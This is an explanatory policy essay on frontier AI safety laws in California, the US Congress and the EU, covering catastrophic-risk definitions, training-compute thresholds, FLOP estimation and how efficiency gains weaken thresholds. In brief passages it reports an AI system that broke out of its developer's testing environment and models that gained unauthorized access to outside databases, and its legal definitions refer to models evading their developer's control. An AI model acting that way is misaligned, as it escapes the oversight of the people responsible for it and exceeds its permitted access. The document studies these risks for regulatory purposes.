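# Safety duties for frontier AI models: how to draw the line between them and ordinary automation

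## What the top tier is for and what it should leave alone

Frontier AI safety laws place special duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, the European Union has comparable rules in its AI Act, and in July 2026 six members of the US House of Representatives introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act. The duties include publishing a safety plan and, in the federal bill, opening the company to outside assessors. Almost all other software, including almost all other AI, falls outside these laws.

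Laws of this kind sort systems or developers into tiers, each with its own legal duties. A model or its developer enters a tier by meeting a trigger, which is a measurable condition such as the amount of computing that went into the model. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so a trigger is nearly always an easily measured proxy for risk. To judge a proxy, a rule-maker first has to know which harm the top tier is meant to prevent.

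### Three systems

Ordinary automation is software that does a bounded job and has no plausible path to mass harm through its own general abilities. One example is a program that sends invoices under $10,000 to a department manager and larger ones to the finance director. It can do nothing else, and when it misfires, the company pays a supplier late or twice. The category also includes narrow machine learning, such as the spam filters and translation tools that, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, have been part of daily life for decades. A simple controller on a chlorine tank also counts, even though it can kill people, because the danger comes from the chlorine and not from the software's general abilities. Chemical safety law is the place to deal with that danger.

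A model that ranks job applicants is a harder case. Suppose an employer trains it on past hiring decisions, and it learns to mark people down for gaps in employment that mostly affect women. Thousands of qualified applicants may lose out and never learn why. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named hiring, along with housing and healthcare, as a field where AI had deepened discrimination. The harm is real and can spread widely, but it arises because someone uses the scores to decide who gets a job. The same scores would hurt nobody if a researcher used them to study past hiring. The employer (the "deployer", in legal language) chooses the job, sees who gets an interview and can hand the decision back to a person, so the sensible remedy is a rule on use that requires employers to test the ranking for bias, tell applicants about it and comply with civil rights law. Such a rule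 can and should cover spreadsheet formulas as well as neural networks, since the rejected applicant suffers the same loss either way.

A general model may be able to write software, run programs, browse the web and send messages. Its developer cannot list its uses in advance, because customers will invent most of them after release. The same ability to find flaws in code helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. A rule on use would bind the engineer's employer, but the intruder would ignore it. The developer, however, can test the model before anyone else uses it, guard its trained parameters against theft and decide whether to release it. Trouble may sometimes start without an outside user. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its own developer's testing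 environment that same week. A duty that began only when a customer started using the system would have come too late.

California's law and the federal bill define a foundation model, in nearly identical wording, as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The applicant-ranking model does not meet this definition, because it produces one sort of output for one purpose. Many small chatbots do meet it, but most of them could not help anyone cause a disaster. The US statutes therefore add a size threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

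An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are steps on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would then be its speed. 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The 2023 executive order also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26.

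Both kinds of rule can apply to the same product. If an employer builds its applicant ranking on a frontier model, the employer is responsible for the ranking and the developer is responsible for the model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps these responsibilities separate. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but states could still regulate deployers and users through civil rights, consumer protection and privacy law.

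### What counts as a catastrophe

The federal bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or one that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

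- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, serious injuries count toward the 50, so an incident with no deaths can qualify. The model need only contribute materially, so an incident can still qualify when a human attacker is to blame. A model that escapes its controls but harms nobody does not meet the definition, although the bill separately lists loss of control among the incidents developers must report. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion.

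California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses almost the same definition, but its weapons clause refers to "expert-level assistance" and omits cyber weapons. If a human hacker used a model's advice to do $2 billion of damage, the federal wording would cover the case, but California's would cover it only if the model had acted without meaningful oversight or evaded control.

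Both texts exclude lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The most important exclusion covers information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. It follows the concept of marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend to policymakers. Marginal risk is the risk a foundation model adds to those society already faces from, for instance, search engines. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer.

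The definition is partly circular. Only a frontier model can pose "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, and a model counts as frontier based on the size of its training run. Under either text, a smaller model that could help someone release a pathogen would pose no catastrophic risk, however many people it endangered.

Discrimination falls outside the top tier. An applicant-ranking model that denies 100,000 people fair consideration causes no physical injury or property damage, and its harm builds up over years. Job losses, eroded privacy and market concentration fall outside for the same reasons. Fraud is less clear. The bill covers theft by false pretense but does not define "single incident", so lawyers could argue either way about whether ten thousand small thefts by one unsupervised model over a month count as one.

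This selection leaves out many harms for which the evidence was stronger in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, list scams, sexual imagery made without consent, bias and privacy violations as harms with clear evidence. They put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a second group, where the evidence was growing but still unclear. That gap has since narrowed, most plainly for hacking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These incidents are still far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The better argument for the selection is that the harms left out are easier to correct than the effects of a pandemic. When a hiring tool discriminates, a regulator can find the pattern,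 stop it and compensate people, and existing law already provides much of what the regulator needs.

### How the laws came about

Executive Order 14110 set the first legal threshold of this kind in the United States in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). California had meanwhile tried to go further. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in ways much like those on the later lists, and required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model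 under their control (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill's scope rested on cost and computation instead of actual risk.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their California Report appeared in June 2025. It called thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised against using training compute alone. SB 53 became law that September, a year to the day after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it dropped the shutdown requirement, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a lighter touch, aimed at the largest developers and the riskiest models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB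 315 followed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says they have the same core priorities. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan names all three state statutes among those the bill would override. When LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the bill's status, it had only been referred to two House committees. Separately, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which the director of the National Security Agency chooses the "covered frontier models".

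### Missed systems and needlessly caught ones

Bommasani and colleagues describe good regulation as proportionate, meaning that the burden on a company matches the risk its work creates. A threshold can only approximate this, because risk increases gradually while the legal duties begin all at once. Any threshold will therefore miss some dangerous systems and needlessly catch some harmless ones. Moving it reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better proxy for risk.

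Wrongly exempting a developer can cost far more than needlessly covering one. Let C be the yearly cost of the duties to one developer, L the loss from a catastrophe, p the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the duties, and r the share of that chance that the duties remove. Covering the developer is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose the duties cost $5 million a year and halve the risk. For a $1 billion catastrophe, coverage is worthwhile once the yearly chance exceeds 1 in 100. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The more extreme the harm, the more needless coverage a reasonable rule-maker will accept to avoid wrongly exempting a developer.

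This argument has a limit that people who make it often overlook. Harmless systems vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Applying the same $5 million duty to 20,000 software firms would cost $100 billion a year, as much as the larger catastrophe in the example, whether or not anything goes wrong. A regulator with 20,000 safety plans to read would also read the important ones badly. Unequal costs justify drawing a generous line around the most capable models, but not extending it to ordinary automation such as the invoice router.

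Newsom's veto message criticized SB 1047 both for missing dangerous systems and for covering harmless uses. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the public would get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This second objection is weaker, because SB 1047 put its safety duties on whoever trained the model. A clinic using a large model to book appointments would have had no duties under them. The first objection was sound, and the California Legislature conceded it a year later. Its findings in SB 53 state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. California knowingly accepted that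 the law would miss some dangerous systems in order to spare small firms.

The federal bill directs the Commerce Department official in charge to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. No threshold can do both perfectly, and the bill does not specify whether officials should worry more about covering too much or too little. A drafter who wants officials to lean toward caution when the evidence is unclear has to write that into the text.

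### What makes a good trigger

A good trigger tracks risk and is hard to evade. Developers can tell in advance whether it applies to them, and outsiders can check their answer.

The most important quality of a trigger is that it tracks risk, because otherwise it sorts companies for no purpose. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from what the rule is for. Head count is a reasonable measure if the aim is to spare small businesses, but it is a poor measure of danger, since some leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are small by that standard.

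Developers need to know in advance whether the law covers them because some precautions only work early. A developer can estimate how much computing it will use before training begins, but it can get test results only once there is a model to test, and it learns the effect on the public only after release. A company that discovers after release that the law covered it can no longer choose its training data more carefully. The need for early notice conflicts with the demand that a trigger follow risk, because actual damage would be the most accurate measure of danger but is the last to be known.

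Outside checking guards against a conflict of interest. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule applied. The result was "widespread null compliance," in which outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was breaking the rule or had judged itself exempt. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions, to prefer ones that are simple to apply, that a company can apply early and that parties other than the developer can verify.

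Neither the three considerations highlighted in the California Report nor the list in SB 53 mentions evasion, which is a gap. If a company can get below a line with paperwork, such as by moving a model into a new subsidiary with no revenue, some company eventually will. Both SB 53 and the federal bill count affiliates together for this reason or a similar one. Ideally, the cheapest way to stay below the line would be to build a less dangerous system. Training compute appealed to lawmakers partly because it is hard to evade, since nobody has found a way to train a large model without a lot of it and developers have to budget for it before they begin.

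## Counting training compute as a first screen

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods and let developers choose.

### Two ways to make the count

One method starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a simple formula:

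training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the model's 405 billion parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 70 days, or roughly 6 million seconds, the total is again 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

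The two methods use different records, so an auditor with access to both can catch a false figure in either. Parameter and token counts come from the developer's research staff, while chip numbers and running times also appear in invoices and data-centre logs. Utilisation is the weakest input. If the auditor assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its own worked examples, the Llama total would rise to 4.8 × 10^25.

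The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. For Llama this makes no legal difference, because anything from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute for the model to count as a frontier model in California. The margin matters more near a threshold, since a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

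The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full parameter count would overstate their training compute. For those models, a developer should count only the parameters used for each token.

Compute also reflects how much data a model was trained on, which its size alone does not. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

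### The European rule in full

The EU AI Act places two tiers of duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers in the lower tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

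The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, without giving a number. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and neither is one that only plays chess or forecasts the weather. An unusually versatile model can qualify with less compute. A program that ranks job applicants would normally fail both criteria, since it generates no language and needs far less compute.

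The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The legal test is capability, and compute is evidence of it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has very many users, and it can change the threshold.

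#### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 line, a provider counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, which is the main training run, and the fine-tuning that follows. It also includes generating synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model, unless that data is publicly available. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. If a provider merges the parameters of existing models into a new one, it also counts the compute used to train them.

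Safety testing does not count, and neither do failed experiments whose results the provider discarded. In distillation, where a new model is trained on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the provider may also leave out the parent's training. This is a large omission, because a company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, distill it into a small model, and report only the compute used to train the small model and generate its training data.

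For the 10^23 line the count is narrower. It takes in only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters.

#### Notifying the Commission

Providers have to reserve chips in advance for large training runs, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, so the notice can fall due before the model exists. The provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation.

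A provider whose estimate is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission.

#### Contesting the presumption

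A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which it should support with test scores, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

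The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

This procedure should become more useful with time, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed until someone amends it, while the Commission states that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest in the world in 2023. By September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models, had used about 40 times as much. A provider whose model is near the threshold now has a fair chance of showing that it is far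 from the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model's total exceeds 10^25.

#### The one-third rule

Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties.

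Few companies will reach that level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The limit is a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes proportionally more compute. A fixed limit would catch small changes to big models and miss large changes to small ones. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed limit, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

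The one-third test gives an odd result for Llama 3.1 405B. A third of the model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to Llama and stay below the indicative test, while a company that trained a weaker model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 would face the presumption. If the modifier does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so a modifier of Llama who knows the total gets almost four times the allowance of one who does not. The Commission can correct for both problems because the test is only indicative, but a drafter copying the rule would do better to add a fixed ceiling.

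The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The case for starting with compute

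Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion.

The argument for screening models by training compute depends above all on a link between compute and capability. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, and call its error the "loss". As developers train models with more compute, parameters and data, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks, and a model that is better at a task such as writing software can do more damage if someone misuses it.

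Each step in that chain is less reliable than the one before. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but practical abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. The step from ability to danger depends on matters outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

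Epoch AI provides some evidence of how crude this screen is. It often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. When its researchers tried this method on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The comparison covered only models of broadly similar efficiency, so it shows the link between compute and test scores at its strongest. Even so, an estimate accurate to within a factor of two can separate a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^25, though not 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

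Compute is also a useful first screen because a developer knows the approximate total before training starts. The law can therefore require strong security from the first day, which matters because a thief who copies the parameters has the whole model.

A regulator could also check compute without seeing a model's training data or design, by comparing the developer's report with the records of cloud companies, which already bill by the chip-hour. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google and Meta train large models of their own. They have no separate cloud company whose records could be compared with theirs, so a regulator would need a right to inspect their own records. The industry also has no common standard for measuring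 and reporting compute, so a statute should specify what to count, as the EU guidelines do.

The last main advantage is that a high line exempts small organisations, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. These figures look low. The Llama run described above comes to about 27 million chip-hours. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100, it would cost about $48 million, or nearly $13 million for each 10^25. At either price, almost no university laboratory could afford a run that crosses the EU line, but a well-funded start-up could. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes some from the young companies Mistral and Inflection. The American line exempts many more firms, though both lines will exempt fewer as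 computing gets cheaper.

#### A filter and its limits

Both papers recommend compute only as a filter. A model above the line should get closer scrutiny, and the results should determine which safeguards its developer needs. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute line is a good reason to require a notice to the regulator, tests and a risk assessment, but not to ban a release. They would allow a few precautions to start automatically, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

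Using training compute as a first screen has been compared to how the US Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated sites. The agency first checks whether a pollutant's concentration is above a set level. It carries out a full study of the risk only if it is, since the concentration alone cannot establish what harm the pollutant is doing.

The threshold should also be higher when the duties are stricter, because covering a model needlessly then imposes a greater burden. The European rule mostly fits the recommended pattern, because a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess the model's risks and reduce the ones it finds. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, should not depend on compute at all.

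Unlike the EU, they would count only pre-training compute, for three reasons: research on scaling laws relates performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be a burden. The last reason is convincing for the many companies that adapt someone else's model, but the one-third rule already excuses nearly all of them. It is weaker for the original developer, which plans its later training and knows how much compute it will use. Fine-tuning did add little in 2024, but that may not stay true. If later training grows, a pre-training count would miss more of what makes a model capable, so the broader count is safer for the original developer. California uses the broader count. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53's total covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which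 a model improves by trial and error.

### How many models cross each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. The paper takes these counts from Epoch AI and forecasts their growth. It assumes that the computing power devoted to AI will increase about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and that developers will divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

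| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The forecasts also rely on a database of notable models, so they are probably too low.

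The totals are only a rough guide to legal caseloads. Some of the models will come from Chinese developers that never offer them in Europe or the United States, and some developers who modify existing models may acquire duties without appearing in the count. Even so, an office set up in 2025 to supervise 30 models above the EU line should expect several times as many by 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. This only mildly supports the other forecast, since both extrapolate from Epoch's database. Epoch also counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, which roughly indicates how many could fall in the EU's lower tier.

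Epoch AI's detailed list from June 2025 includes 33 models above 10^25. Two of them have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch marks the Claude figure as speculative and thinks the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, which xAI released the following month, brings the number above 10^26 to three, or two without Claude Opus 4. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment also reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the line. By December 2026 the list was eighteen months old, and the forecasts suggest that the real number is now in the tens.

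Some commentary still claims that no model has passed 10^26 operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* includes this claim and also describes President Trump's orders of January 2025. The claim was soon out of date, because xAI released Grok-3 that February. Epoch estimated Grok-3's training compute from the training time, the available hardware and xAI's own statements. Even if the true total were only a third of that estimate, it would exceed 10^26. A legislator who relied on the older claim would wrongly conclude that the American threshold applies only to future models.

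Compute counts have a wide margin of error because developers often keep the inputs secret. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three and "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty. Eight of the 33 models on the June 2025 list have no numerical estimate; Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out that another 22 belonged on the list. These estimates can show roughly how many models would exceed a threshold, but they can't prove that a particular company has crossed it. To prove that, a regulator needs the developer's own figures and the right to check them against the chip records.

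## Where compute stops following risk

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is a third of the EU threshold, a thirtieth of the American one and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Yet DeepSeek-V3 performed close to the best models of its day. Even with the Commission's 30% margin of error added, the total would be 4.3 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25. The compute threshold alone would miss such a model, though the Commission could designate it individually.

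DeepSeek had good commercial reasons to economise on compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that American export controls had left most Chinese developers short of chips, so they had to get more out of each one. A clause against evasion would therefore not cover a model like this. For each practice that weakens the link between compute and risk, the drafter has to ask whether developers would adopt it even without the rule, and whether different wording would cover it.

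### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, by redesigning models, adjusting the training procedure and choosing training text more carefully. They do this to save money, and would continue even if there were no compute thresholds.

Estimates of how fast compute efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving roughly two- to sixfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the central figure from earlier work as 2.83-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked at models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them, and found that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year. Individual estimates ran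 from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the range of published estimates at threefold to sixtyfold.

Patel and Han (2026) found a slower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models that combined public designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold over the period, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models.

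The rate determines how long a threshold stays useful. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a cautious legislature sets the line at 10^25, leaving a tenfold margin. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it is 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and soon afterwards a developer can build the dangerous model below the line. At tenfold a year the margin is gone in one year. In general:

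years of protection = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 3.6 years |
| 2.83-fold | Earlier estimate given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years |
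| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year |
| 60-fold | Top of the range in Barnett | 7 months |

A margin of one to two years is a reasonable planning assumption, though the evidence for any single rate is poor. At a rate of threefold a year, even a hundredfold margin would last only about four years, and it would bring in far more developers from the start.

Drafters can deal with better pre-training algorithms by giving an official the power to lower the compute threshold as the algorithms improve. Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if these algorithms were the only change.

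#### The 2026 measurements

OpenAI released the newest evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. It gives the loss as "log-perplexity", which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower value means that the model predicts the code better.

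Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

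The "seven times" figure does not belong in the formula above because it compares two rates at which loss fell, and OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model took. Bigger training runs and better algorithms both lower the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commenter gw (2026) suggests that the jump occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, much of the improvement may have come from larger runs, which a compute threshold would detect. If most of it came from greater efficiency, existing thresholds are becoming outdated faster than the older estimates imply. A regulator could find out by requiring developers to report loss and training compute together.

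The formula should also leave out the price of using a finished model, which depends partly on what chips cost, how hard companies compete and how large a model they choose to serve. In 2024 Ball repeated a rumour that the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then in service were 80–90% smaller than the originals. Shrinking a model makes each answer cheaper, but somebody still had to train the large one first. A drafter who mistook falling prices for falling training requirements could lower the threshold much too quickly.

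### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

After pre-training, developers now train their models on many problems in mathematics, programming and science, and reward the attempts that succeed. The models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. This training can add a lot of ability for little compute.

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each answer. OpenAI has not published the compute figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

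DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Reasoning training raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. According to Epoch, this training took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model was still at 40% of the EU threshold after the most important change in its abilities.

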